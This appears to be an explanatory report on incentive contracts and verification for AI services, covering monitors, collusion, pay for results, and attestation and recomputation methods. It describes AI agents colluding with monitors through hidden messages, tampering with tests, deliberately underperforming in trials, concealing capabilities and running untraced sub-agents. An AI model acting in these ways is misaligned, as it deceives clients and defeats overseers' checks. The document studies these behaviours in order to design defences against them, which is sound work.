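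Such reviews have little effect when breaches are rare. Suppose a monitor spends 0.2 checking each answer and catches 60% of breaches, and a judge who never errs reviews 10% of the answers it approves. If 1% of answers contain a breach, a monitor that approves everything without looking lets through breaches in 0.6% of answers that it would have caught by checking, and the judge finds a tenth of those. The penalty for each breach the judge finds this way would have to exceed 0.2 ÷ 0.0006, or about 333, to make checking worthwhile.

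*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman, 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when looking takes effort and only the monitor knows what it saw. The designer occasionally has an agent break the rules on purpose and pays the monitor for noticing.

For example, suppose a check costs the monitor 0.2 and always reveals whether the agent breached. The enforcer secretly tells the agent to breach on a random 5% of tasks and does not fine it for those breaches. The monitor gets a bonus for each planted breach it reports, and pays a fine if it reports a breach on any other task.

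1. A monitor that stays silent without looking misses the bonus on 5% of tasks. A bonus above 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4 makes looking worthwhile.
2. A monitor that reports a breach on every task collects every bonus without looking, but also pays the fine on 95% of tasks. A fine above 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21, makes this worse than looking.

The minimum bonus averages 0.2 per task, so the enforcer pays the monitor roughly what its work costs. If the monitor catches only 60% of breaches and wrongly reports a breach in 5% of compliant tasks, the bonus must rise to about 7.3 and the fine to about 0.38.

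The same contract can deter breaches that nobody planted. The monitor doesn't know which tasks the enforcer chose, so when it finds a breach, it will probably expect a bonus for reporting it. At the minimum bonus and fine, reporting pays if more than about one in twenty of the breaches it finds are planted. The enforcer knows which breaches it ordered and can fine the agent for the others.

The agent is still instructed to break the rules 5% of the time. Rahman emphasises *virtual enforcement*, in which agents almost always follow the desired plan. The enforcer can reduce planted breaches to 1% of tasks, but the bonus then has to exceed 20, and it keeps growing as planted breaches become rarer. Planted breaches also spoil work, although the enforcer knows which tasks are affected and can have them redone.

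Designers can use the same planted breaches to estimate the detection rate *p*. Both uses fail if the monitor can recognise a planted breach, since it would then check only those tasks. The agent could also tell the monitor which breaches the enforcer had ordered, in return for a share of the bonus.

### Collusion between inspector and inspected

In the solver-auditor example, an auditor that catches a breach earns 1 by reporting it, and the solver loses 2. Both gain if the solver pays the auditor anything between 1 and 2 to keep quiet. Doubling the solver's loss raises the upper limit to 4, so a harsher penalty makes bribery easier to arrange.

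As one remedy, Gary Becker and the economist George Stigler proposed in 1974 paying enforcers enough to make collusion irrational. Here the auditor would need a reward of at least 2 for each breach it catches. But a reward that large also makes false accusations more profitable, so the contract needs a way to punish them.

Random review also discourages collusion. Suppose a judge checks 10% of the answers that the auditor approves, and the solver loses the usual 2 if the judge finds a hidden breach. Collusion saves the pair 1 in total, so it stops being worthwhile if 10% of their combined penalties exceeds 1. The auditor's penalty must therefore be more than 8.

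An AI monitor may collude with the agent it inspects without being bribed. Agarwal and colleagues cite research showing that language models can collude through messages hidden in ordinary text, and that similar models tend to make the same errors. A monitor built on the same model as the agent might miss a breach for either reason, so it is safer to use a different model from a different developer. The designer should also restrict messages between the agent and the monitor to a channel that the enforcer can read.

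An agent can also silence a monitor with threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, analyse a game in which the agent may retaliate against a monitor that reports it. If the principal intervenes after every complaint and only then, every intervention proves that the monitor complained. The principal can protect the monitor by ignoring some complaints and sometimes intervening when there are none. If it intervened after 60% of complaints and in 20% of other cases, complaining would raise the chance of intervention, and so of retaliation, by 40 percentage points instead of 100. Auditing randomly chosen answers gives similar protection, because an audit doesn't prove that anyone complained.

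Adding a second monitor to watch the first may only add another party to bribe. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) studies a chain in which each monitor watches the one before it, none has any ethical motive, and neighbours can make private deals to avoid punishments that hurt them both. Under these conditions, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments can be unlimited. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had suggested closing the chain into a loop, so that the original agent watches the last monitor, but this gives the agent indirect power over its own monitor.

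A designer can escape this result by breaking one of its assumptions. Monitors that don't know whose work they are checking, or who will check theirs, can't easily make deals with their neighbours in the chain. The chain can also end with someone who doesn't need a reward for checking, such as the customer, who is harmed by bad work and can check a few cases directly.

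## Paying for measured results instead of prescribed conduct

Fines, lost business and inspections all depend on evidence of what an agent did. A principal can sometimes do without that evidence by paying for results, if good results are more likely when the agent does the agreed work. A client that can't tell which language model a provider ran can still test the answers and pay only for those that pass.

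### The least-cost contract

The principal first picks the action *h* that it wants. Each action *a* costs the agent c(a) and leads to result *j* with probability P(j | a). The contract sets a payment w_j for each result. Payments can't be negative, because the agent has limited liability. The cheapest contract that secures *h* solves this problem:

- minimise the expected payment, Σ P(j | h) × w_j, summed over all results
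- subject to Σ P(j | h) × w_j − c(h) ≥ Σ P(j | a) × w_j − c(a) for every other action *a*
- with w_j ≥ 0 for every result *j*.

The second line requires that *h* leave the agent at least as well off as any other action. Because the problem only multiplies the payments by known numbers and adds the results, it is a *linear programme*, which computers can solve quickly. The standard procedure, described in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, is to solve one programme for each action the principal might want, then choose the action that leaves the principal with the most.

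Suppose a provider can run a strong model at a cost of 1 per job or a weak one at no cost. The client applies a test that the strong model passes 90% of the time and the weak one 60%. The client pays a bonus *B* for a pass and nothing for a failure. The provider earns at least as much by running the strong model if 0.9*B* − 1 ≥ 0.6*B*, so *B* must be at least 1 ÷ 0.3 = 3.33. At that minimum, the client pays an average of 0.9 × 3.33 = 3.00 per job.

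| Weak model passes | Bonus for a pass | Expected payment | Provider keeps after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.33 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 1.43 | 1.29 | 0.29 |
| never | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0 |

The bonus is as large as the fine that would deter the weak model, but it costs the client more, because the client has to pay it whenever the provider passes.

The poorer test costs the client 1.71 more per job, the gap between the first two rows, so the client should be willing to pay up to that much for the better one. With the poorer test, the client gains from the strong model only if its answers are worth over 3.00 more than the weak model's. If they are worth 2 more, using the strong model would create a gain of 1 to share, but the client will choose the weak one. A provider with money could solve this by paying the client up to 2.00 for the contract.

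### Which results should earn the pay

A payment deters the weak model best if it depends on a result that the weak model rarely achieves. Suppose the client divides the passes in the first test into two grades:

| | Excellent | Acceptable | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Weak model | 10% | 50% | 40% |

If the client pays only for excellent answers, the bonus is 1 ÷ (0.45 − 0.10) = 2.86 and the expected payment is 1.29. Recording the grade saves as much as switching to a test that the weak model passes only 20% of the time. Paying for acceptable answers would be counterproductive because the weak model produces them more often than the strong one does.

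If payment for result j earns the provider 1 on average when it uses the strong model, it earns the provider P(j | weak) ÷ P(j | strong) on average when it uses the weak one. When the provider chooses between only two actions, the least-cost contract therefore pays only for the result with the lowest ratio. That result can be rare and its bonus large, so a provider that dislikes risk may prefer a more expensive contract that pays out more often.

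*Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) applies this approach to AI services. It proposes paying providers for performance instead of by the token. Under its contracts, which work like statistical tests, the client checks whether the evidence favours the agreed model and pays if it does.

The client may not know the provider's costs, so the team also designed contracts that don't depend on them. These correspond to *composite* tests, which must distinguish the agreed model from every alternative. Suppose the provider also has a medium model that passes 80% of the time, and the client knows only that a substitute saves the provider at most 1. The bonus must then be 1 ÷ (0.9 − 0.8) = 10, and the expected payment is 9.00. If the client knew that the medium model saved only 0.1, a bonus of 3.33 would be enough, because the provider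 would lose 0.33 in expected bonuses by switching to that model. Knowing this would save the client 6.00 per job on average.

Language models may choose contracts of this kind themselves. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Kirshner and colleagues (2025) let models act as principals and choose between incentive, trust and bonus contracts. The models preferred enforceable incentive contracts to trust contracts, and came closer to the theoretical predictions when they deliberated more.

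### A cheap test followed by an expensive one

The client can reserve its best test for some of the answers. In a 2026 paper on adaptive contracts by Saig and colleagues, the client first sees a free, rough signal and then decides, under rules fixed in the contract, whether to pay for a closer evaluation.

The client can combine the free test above, which the models pass 90% and 60% of the time, with a second, independent test that costs 0.50 and that they pass 90% and 20% of the time. The client then pays only for answers that pass both.

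| Evaluation | Expected payment | Expected cost of testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Second test only | 1.29 | 0.50 | 1.79 |
| Both tests on every answer | 1.17 | 0.50 | 1.67 |
| Second test only after a pass | 1.17 | 0.45 | 1.62 |

An answer that fails the first test earns nothing either way, so testing it again would waste money. The adaptive contract beats the free test alone if the second test costs less than about 2.03.

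Saig and colleagues calculated such contracts from real evaluation data. In one study, the provider could answer 805 prompts with any of three older OpenAI models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4o. The client could check for free whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, or use an expensive evaluation to find out whether people preferred it to an answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers assumed that a preferred answer was worth $2 to the client. Under the best contract, the client evaluated only short answers, paid $0.47 for each one that people preferred, and paid $0.03 for any long answer. This gave the provider reason to use GPT-4o and left the client with $1.00 per answer, 14% more than the best contract without adaptive inspection.

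Length was informative partly because GPT-4o mini, the cheapest of the three models, tended to write longer answers than GPT-4o. The calculation assumes that each model writes at its usual length, but a provider can tell any model to be brief. If providers began adjusting length, a client would have to recalculate the contract.

A second study used coding tasks with automated tests. The client ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When the extra tests were cheap, the best contract had the client run them after the code passed both initial tests. As their price rose, the client ran them only after the code failed both, and eventually not at all. A good model rarely fails both initial tests, so running the extra tests only after two failures keeps their number down.

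Evaluation can also use up the whole gain from the work. In one of the paper's examples, the agreed action costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the client. The client pays 1 for the work and, because the free signal is uninformative, another 1 for an inspection, which leaves it with no gain.

Finding the best adaptive contract is easy if there are few models to choose from or if the two evaluations are independent, but in general, even finding an approximately optimal contract is *NP-hard*, which means no known method is fast on every large problem.

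### Contracts that the client can end at any time

Judging several jobs together gives better evidence of which model the provider used, and so lowers the payment needed. Suppose the provider completes five jobs before the client tests any of them, and earns a bonus only if all five pass. The provider earns it 59% of the time with the strong model and 8% with the weak one. A bonus of 9.75 for the batch is enough to make the strong model worth using, and the expected payment per job is 1.15 instead of 3.00.

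This depends on both sides knowing how long the contract will last. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, point out that customers usually buy AI services through subscriptions or pay-as-you-go access, which they can end whenever they like. They show that two common payment rules can then fail:

- **Paying for a perfect record.** If the client leaves after the first failure, the record always contains a failure and the provider earns nothing. It might as well run the cheapest model.
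- **Paying for each success.** If the client leaves after the first success, the provider earns exactly one payment whichever model it runs. It then prefers the model with the lower cost per success.

The second problem arises with real prices. On a public ranking of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 61% of tasks at a cost of 27.03 per task, and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 50% at 8.05 per task. The average cost per success is 27.03 ÷ 0.61 = 44.3 with Opus and 8.05 ÷ 0.50 = 16.1 with Sonnet. Sonnet is 28.2 cheaper per success for the provider, and raising the payment per success doesn't change this difference.

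Velasevic and colleagues found the contract that secures the better model with the smallest maximum payment, whatever rule the client uses to decide when to leave. It pays a fixed amount *B* at the end unless the record is more likely under the weak model than under the strong one. If the strong model passes 90% of the time and the weak one 60%, each success multiplies the weak-to-strong likelihood ratio by 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 2/3, and each failure multiplies it by 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4. The provider earns *B* if the final ratio is 1 or less, so a record with one failure needs at least four successes.

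To find the required payment, *B*, the client considers every rule for leaving. For each rule, it divides the provider's expected saving from using the weak model by the difference between the provider's chances of being paid with each model. *B* is the largest result. If the contract lasts at most three jobs, the largest result comes from always staying for all three. The weak model then saves 3, and the provider's chance of being paid is 0.9³ = 72.9% with the strong model and 0.6³ = 21.6% with the weak one, so *B* is 3 ÷ (0.729 − 0.216) = 5.85.

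A client could exploit this contract by leaving as soon as the record looks bad. Over three jobs, a provider that always ran the strong model would then go unpaid 27% of the time. It would still earn 4.26 on average against costs of 2.71, and its profit would be smaller if it ran the weak model.

The contract can offer honest providers more protection by withholding payment only when the record is more than 1/α times as likely under the weak model. An honest provider then loses its payment with probability at most α, no matter when the client leaves. But a lower α requires a larger *B*, and if α is too low, the contract stops working. In this example, α must be above one quarter, because a single failure is only four times as likely under the weak model. Otherwise, a client that left after one job would have to pay whatever the result.

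A client that doesn't know the two models' pass rates can use the provider's advertised success rate instead. The score starts at 1, and each job multiplies it by

1 + λ × (advertised rate − result),

where a success counts as 1, a failure counts as 0, and the client chooses λ before seeing the result. With an advertised rate of 0.9 and λ = 3.33, a success multiplies the score by 2/3 and a failure by 4, exactly as above. In tests based on the two Claude models, values of λ close to the ideal one cost little extra.

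The theorem covers only a choice between two ways of running the service, such as always using the strong model or always using the weak one. In a five-job contract, a provider that has passed the first four jobs can safely run the weak model on the last, because one failure would no longer cost it the payment. The researchers also found that a contract can fail to deter the use of a model that is both worse and more expensive than the one it was designed against, but their contract for Claude Sonnet 4.5, designed to deter the use of 3.7 Sonnet, also worked against every other Claude model on the ranking.

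### Sharing the value of the result

A provider also chooses how long its model works on each answer. Paying by the token rewards length, even when the extra text is useless. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* studies a simple alternative in which the agent receives a fixed share of the result's value.

The paper models accuracy as a curve that rises with the number of tokens *x* and then levels off:

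accuracy = M × (1 − e^(−k(x − b))),

where *M* is the highest accuracy the model can reach, *k* is how quickly it gets there, and *b* is the number of tokens it uses before it starts to get answers right. If a token costs *c* and the agent receives a share α of the value, its best budget is

x = b + (1/k) × ln(αMk ÷ c).

A larger share therefore leads the agent to use more tokens. At some point it may also lead the agent to switch to a better model.

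The paper fitted this curve to small open models on mathematics problems. For Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, *M* was 50, *k* was 0.00529 and *b* was 134. For the version with 3 billion parameters, the figures were 82, 0.00473 and 177. The token costs were 0.005 and 0.02, in units where each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1. These figures give:

| Agent's share | Model the agent chooses | Tokens | Accuracy | Principal keeps |
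|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 billion | about 660 | 47% | 32.8 |
| 40% | 3 billion | about 610 | 71% | 42.9 |

Giving the agent a larger share leaves the principal better off because it leads the agent to switch models. The principal's best offer is the smallest share that triggers the switch, which is 36.7% according to the paper.

When a learning algorithm played the agent for 2,000 rounds, it switched to the better model at about 40.9%. A principal that offered 37% based on the theory would have received the small model's answers and kept only about 30. The learned switching points were typically within 10% to 15% of the predicted ones, but if the prediction is too low, the principal can lose the whole benefit of the better model.

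In one pairing, no share made the agent switch to the better model. Its accuracy didn't justify its cost, even to someone who received the full value, so not securing it was the right outcome. However, the researchers set the token costs themselves, mostly to produce a switching point, so the results test the theory more than they describe the market. They also assume that measuring accuracy costs nothing, which is reasonable for mathematics problems with known answers but not for most commercial work.

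### Extra payments for agents that respond imperfectly

A least-cost contract leaves the agent indifferent between the agreed action and its best alternative, so a small error can change its choice. In an example from *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can produce a good outcome 90% of the time at a cost of 0.80, or 10% of the time at no cost. A good outcome is worth 1.56 to the principal. The smallest sufficient bonus for a good outcome is 0.80 ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 1, which leaves the principal with 0.50 on average. Offering 1.01 would reduce that to 0.49, but offering 0.99 would lead the agent to choose the costless action and leave the principal with 0.06.

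The paper uses the term *nudging* for a small additional payment that guards against such errors. It proves a limit on how much the principal can lose if both sides have learned the values of their actions imperfectly. The limit grows as the results of different actions become harder to tell apart. For instance, if running the strong model might cost 1.05 instead of 1, the bonus must rise by 0.17 when the pass rates are 90% and 60%, but by only 0.07 when they are 90% and 20%.

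The paper is mainly about a series of contracts in which each result affects the next task. Its method alternates between a stage where the agent learns its best response to the current contracts and one where the principal works out the lowest payments for each action it might want in each situation. For a task with *T* steps, this reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium within *T* + 1 rounds if each stage is solved exactly.

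Requiring subgame perfection can lower the principal's payoff. Suppose the agent in the example works twice, and the principal threatens to offer no bonus in the second round if the first goes badly. If the agent believed the threat, the first bonus could fall to 0.90, and the principal's total would rise from 1.00 to about 1.06. But after a bad first round, the principal would do better by offering the usual bonus, so an agent that can work this out would ignore the threat. To make the threat credible, the principal has to commit to it in the contract.

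In small random games, the principal's learned contracts came within 1% to 2% of the best possible result without nudging. The next test was the Coin Game, in which two agents collect coins on a grid and each gets more from coins of its own colour. An outside principal paid them to maximise their combined score. On a 7 × 7 grid, newly trained agents followed its recommendations in 80% to 90% of situations and came close to the best combined score, with payments of about 30% of that score. Paying out the same amount as a fixed proportion of the score worked much less well. On a smaller grid, the principal needed a form of nudging to get good results.

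In the Coin Game, however, the principal saw every move and based its payments on them, so the game is not evidence that the method works when actions are hidden. The principal also brought in money from outside, so the payments didn't have to balance.

### Harms and shortcuts that the measure misses

A payment for results can't prevent harm that doesn't affect those results, and increasing the payment can make the unmeasured parts of the work worse. Suppose a coding agent can save 0.10 per job by skipping a security review, and the client's tests check only whether the program works. Skipping the review is profitable whatever the bonus for passing. If skipping also frees resources that raise the pass rate by 2 percentage points, a bonus of 3.33 adds 0.07 to the gain from skipping, and a bonus of 10 adds 0.20.

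Sometimes a second evaluation can measure the harm too. Saig and colleagues give the example of a code inspection that reduces the payment if it finds security flaws. If nobody can detect the harm before payment is due, the client can hold back part of the fee until any harm would have appeared, or prescribe the review and check that it took place.

Agents may also find ways to score well without doing the work, as Muse did when it guessed the safe option without asking its partner. The linear programme deters only the actions its designer included. Suppose the provider can tamper with the test at a cost of 0.05 and then always pass. With a bonus of 3.33, it nets 3.28 per job by tampering and 2.00 by running the strong model. Raising the bonus widens this gap, because tampering earns the bonus more often than honest work does.

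The client has to make the shortcut fail instead. It can choose the tests at random after the provider delivers the work, and run them on a machine the provider can't reach. It should also measure the weak model's pass rate after someone has tuned the model to pass, just as a monitor needs testing against agents that try to evade it.

### Agents that conceal what they can do

The programme needs the cost and success rate of every action, and the agent often knows these better than the principal. An agent that expects a trial to determine its pay has a reason to do badly in it. Suppose the strong model passes 90% of the time and the weak model 60%, but the provider deliberately fails some trial jobs so that the strong model's rate appears to be 75%. The client would then calculate a bonus of 1 ÷ 0.15 = 6.67. The provider could run the strong model normally afterwards and collect 6.00 per job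 on average, instead of the 3.00 it would have earned after an honest trial.

A more capable agent can imitate a less capable one, but the reverse isn't necessarily possible. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) takes this asymmetry from a model by Dirk Bergemann, Andrew Koh and Stephen Morris. An agent can therefore do at least as much as it shows on a secure test, and may be able to do more.

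*Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) calculates how much an agent can gain by choosing which of its possible actions to reveal. The paper assumes that the principal can verify how often each revealed action succeeds and never suspects the agent of hiding anything.

Suppose a success is worth 10 to the client, and the provider can either do nothing or run a model that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 1. A client that knew this would pay 1 on average and keep 8. What the provider can take from it depends on whether the client can verify costs:

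- **The client can't verify costs.** The provider says that the model costs almost 9 to run. The client believes it and pays almost 9 on average, so it keeps almost nothing. Deng and Li prove that an agent can always take the whole gain in this way.
- **The client can verify costs.** The provider can still waste money to look expensive. It reveals a cheap service that runs the model on a random half of jobs, at an average cost of 0.50, and a full service on which it burns 2 in needless computing, for a real cost of 3. To make the provider choose the full service, the client must pay 2.5 ÷ 0.45 = 5.56 per success. The client keeps 4, the provider keeps 2 and the other 2 is wasted.

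A finer choice of revealed actions can leave the agent better off. Deng and Li show that when the principal can verify costs, the agent can always secure at least 1/e (about 37%) of the largest possible gain. The principal's share can be arbitrarily small, although the principal is better protected when the agent's possible actions don't differ too widely in value.

These are worst cases, because a real client may be suspicious. It can test public models itself, compare their advertised prices or ask several providers to bid. It can also offer terms that don't depend on the provider's claims. In this example, a client that offered half the value of each success would pay 5 per success and keep 4.50 on average, without knowing the provider's costs. The provider would run the model without waste and keep 3.50. A provider that expected many more contracts might still hold back at first, hoping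 to be offered a larger share.

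## Making an agent's conduct provable

When an agent's neglect would show only after payment, the client has to specify the work and then prove that the agent did it. Saig and colleagues distinguish inspecting an outcome, which gives a better measure of quality, from inspecting an action, which reveals what the provider chose to run. Several technical methods make actions easier to inspect by recording hidden conduct in a form that an enforcer can read.

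Suppose a client hires a provider's AI agent to fix bugs in its payment software. Besides delivering fixes that pass the client's tests, the provider must:

- run a named language model at full precision for every step
- have the agent carefully review each fix for security flaws
- keep the client's code private
- run no second agent that uses what the first one learned.

### Activity logs and agent identifiers

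An activity log records what goes into and out of an agent, such as the files it reads and the commands it runs. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that a log can be kept by the *deployer*, which runs the agent and can see everything, or by whoever supplies a tool, who sees only the requests to that tool. In the bug-fixing job, the provider is the deployer, but the client can run the test server and the security scanner itself to keep its own log of when the agent used them.

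A provider that skipped a review might edit its log once a dispute began. A *hash*, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file, makes such edits detectable:

1. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it.
2. Every few minutes, the provider sends the latest hash to the enforcer.
3. In a dispute, the provider hands over the log and the enforcer recomputes the hashes. If the provider has changed or removed an earlier entry, they no longer match.

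Hashing is fast. *NanoZK* (2026), a system for proving AI computations, took about 192 microseconds per hash. But matching hashes show only that the log hasn't changed since the provider sent them. The provider could have falsified or omitted an entry before hashing the log, so the client still has to trust whoever writes it. The scanner's own log is better evidence of a skipped review.

A log helps an enforcer collect a fine only if it shows whose agent acted. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each running agent an identifier, which can link to its owner's legal identity and to certificates of the agent's properties. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and reveal it only when someone needs legal recourse. If the coding agent hands work to sub-agents, the identifier can link their actions to the coding agent. However, according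 to the 2024 paper, there is no method for telling when an agent has created a sub-agent, so the actions of an undeclared sub-agent may go untraced.

Some agents will carry no identifier, perhaps because the owners run them on their own hardware. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace them without universal registration. The affected party puts distinctive text where the agent will read it, and the model's vendor searches its records for that text. This worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade it. A second version, which matches meaning instead of exact words, still worked when the text was reworded.

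A certificate is only as reliable as the check behind it. Chan, Wei and their co-authors give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, often without checking them. Websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. For logs, no standard format has been widely adopted yet, according to *AI Identity* (2026). The contract should therefore specify the log format and who checks each claim.

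### Attestation by trusted hardware

Logs are poor evidence of which model ran, because only the provider sees that. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a computer whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip can sign a statement of what is running inside, which engineers call an *attestation*. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes the procedure:

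1. The hardware platform holds a secret signing key that the provider can't use freely.
2. The provider loads the agent's program into the protected area, and the hardware computes a hash of it.
3. The program runs on the client's input and computes a hash of the input and the answer together.
4. The hardware signs both hashes. The client checks the signature and compares the program's hash with that of the program in the contract.

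The client then knows that this program produced this answer from this input. If the program loads the model separately, it must also check the hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

That hash has to match the file that runs. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) shows that a signature on a model's original weights doesn't verify a quantised copy made from them. If a contract allows quantised copies, an outsider can repeat the conversion and compare hashes, but only if the conversion gives identical results on different machines. One compiler setting in llama.cpp, a widely used program for this conversion, gave identical results on the machines tested, but it was not yet the default in September 2026.

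Attestation requires trust in the chip manufacturers and in whoever hosts the machine. According to *πCreds* (2026), someone with physical access to the machine can invalidate the guarantee, and manufacturers don't promise protection against this. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic. A provider that owns its machines has this access, so a cautious client would ask for a data centre that neither side controls.

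Confidential computing slows a well-configured system only slightly. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their throughput when serving models, while standard software lost 30% to 40%. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai. They assumed the protection was secure and didn't measure the time that attestation takes. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of 4% to 8% on an older NVIDIA chip.

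If computing costs 60 in the earlier 100-unit job, a 3% loss of throughput raises that cost by just under 2. That is much less than the 11.5 that a large deposit would have cost the provider under a weak monitor.

The guarantee covers only the program that the hardware measured. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that checks an agent's model, tools and standing instructions before it runs, but doesn't recheck agents that receive the request later. If the coding agent passed the security review to a second agent elsewhere, the client couldn't tell which model did the review.

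An attestation is a signed digital record, so a *smart contract*, a program on a blockchain that makes payments automatically, could act on it. According to Chan, Wei and colleagues, a main limit on such contracts is that they need a reliable digital link to outside facts. Attestation can supply that link when the fact in question is which model ran.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a provider demonstrate that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. The client doesn't have to trust the provider's hardware. *NanoZK* does this one layer of the model at a time:

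1. The provider publishes a *commitment* to the model's weights, a value that fixes them without revealing them.
2. It runs the model and commits to the result after every layer.
3. For each layer, it produces a proof that the result follows from the previous one and the committed weights.
4. The client checks each proof, checks that the layers connect, and compares the weight commitment with the one for the agreed model.

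The client still needs someone to link the commitment to the model's name. Anyone can do this if the weights are public. If they are secret, the proof shows that the provider used the same model each time, but not that it was the one advertised. An independent tester could provide that link by evaluating the model under the same commitment.

These proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an earlier system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The proof took 388 seconds to produce and 2.4 seconds to check. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days.

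That estimate assumes a separate proof for each token. One pass over a finished text gives the model's scores for every token in it, so a single proof may be enough. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system for proving how a model was trained. Proofs of the operations it covers took 16 to 131 seconds for 512 tokens, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters.

A coding agent may read far more than 512 tokens. For models of just over a billion parameters, one step of attention, the calculation that weighs tokens against one another, took 56% to 64% of the proving time, or roughly half a minute. A text ten times as long has a hundred times as many pairs of tokens, so if the proving time grows in proportion to the number of pairs, that step alone would take most of an hour.

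*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster method. The provider commits to all the intermediate results in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds. But the proof is about 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, and it reveals some of the model's weights.

A proof of the model's calculation also doesn't show what the rest of the agent did, such as whether it ran the scanner or kept the client's code private.

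### Recomputation by a third party

An auditor with its own copy of the model can rerun some of the work and compare the results, but they may differ even when the work was done honestly. Karvonen and his co-authors cite a test in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random word choice switched off and produced 80 different answers. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly and occasionally change a word in the answer.

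Their main method, Token-DiFR, allows for this:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a *seed*, a number that determines every random choice.
2. At each step, the model scores the possible next tokens. The software adds random noise based on the seed and picks the token with the highest total.
3. The auditor feeds the finished text to its own copy, reproduces the totals, and finds the token it would have picked.
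4. It measures how far the provider's token falls short of its own choice and averages this gap over many tokens.

Suppose the auditor's copy gives "return" a total of 9.1, "raise" 9.0 and "print" 4.1. If the provider's answer contains "raise", the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it contains "print", the gap is 5, which is much more suspicious.

When the provider was honest, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish a model from a copy quantised to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, although the largest model tested needed a few thousand when the hardware varied. The text classifiers that Cai and colleagues trained could not make this distinction. The method can because the shared seed leaves the provider very little freedom in what the model writes.

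Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that exact matches are often possible. The provider has to record:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model between chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chip processed together at each step, known as the *batch size*.

In the main tests, a program running on ordinary processors used this information to reproduce exactly the intermediate results that a 4-billion-parameter model had produced on four types of NVIDIA chip. The method fails if the software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, which Cankaya found only in some quantised models.

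An auditor can rerun a random sample of the work instead of all of it. If a share *s* of the records is false and the auditor checks *k* records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. Suppose the bug-fixing job takes 20,000 model calls and the provider uses a cheaper model on 5% of them. If the auditor checks 50 calls, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them used the cheaper model.

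Exact matching makes each check a clear pass or fail, which matters because false alarms add up over many checks. If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest calls, an honest provider has a 39% chance of at least one flag in 50 checks. Without exact matching, the contract would have to require several flags or judge all the calls together.

Another version of DiFR compares compressed records of the model's internal state, and can detect 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. These records prove that the agreed model could have processed the text, but not that it generated it. A provider could generate an answer with a small model and then run the agreed model over it. This may save some computation, because processing finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it, according to figures from Karvonen and his co-authors. They argue that it saves nothing, because the provider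 still has to run the agreed model. Exact recomputation might detect the substitution, because the two ways of running a model can round differently.

### What a proof of computation leaves out

The methods cover different breaches of the bug-fixing contract. The table shows which ones each method can reveal.

| Breach | Scanner's log | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
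| Using a cheaper model on some steps | no | yes | yes, for steps with a proof | yes, if the sample includes one |
| Skipping the security review | yes | yes, if the attested program includes the review | only if the proofs cover the whole transcript | only if the auditor has the whole transcript |
| Reviewing carelessly | no | no | no | no |
| Sending the client's code to someone else | no | only if the attested program controls every exit | no | no |
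| Running a second agent on another machine | no | no | no | no |

A verified transcript shows how many tokens the model generated, so a provider can't reduce effort by delivering a short review and claiming it was long. But the agent can fill a long review with empty remarks, and a model that deliberately overlooks flaws will pass every test of whether the right model ran. *AI Identity* makes the same point about intent, noting that trusted hardware will run any program it is given and a log will record whatever the agent does.

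*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system that attests that an agent's observed actions fit limits derived from its authorised job, and looks for patterns across agents on the same group of machines. It could reveal that a coding agent opened files it didn't need, or that two agents acted together. A careless review would still pass if it involved all the right actions, so to catch this the client would have to plant known flaws or pay for a second review.

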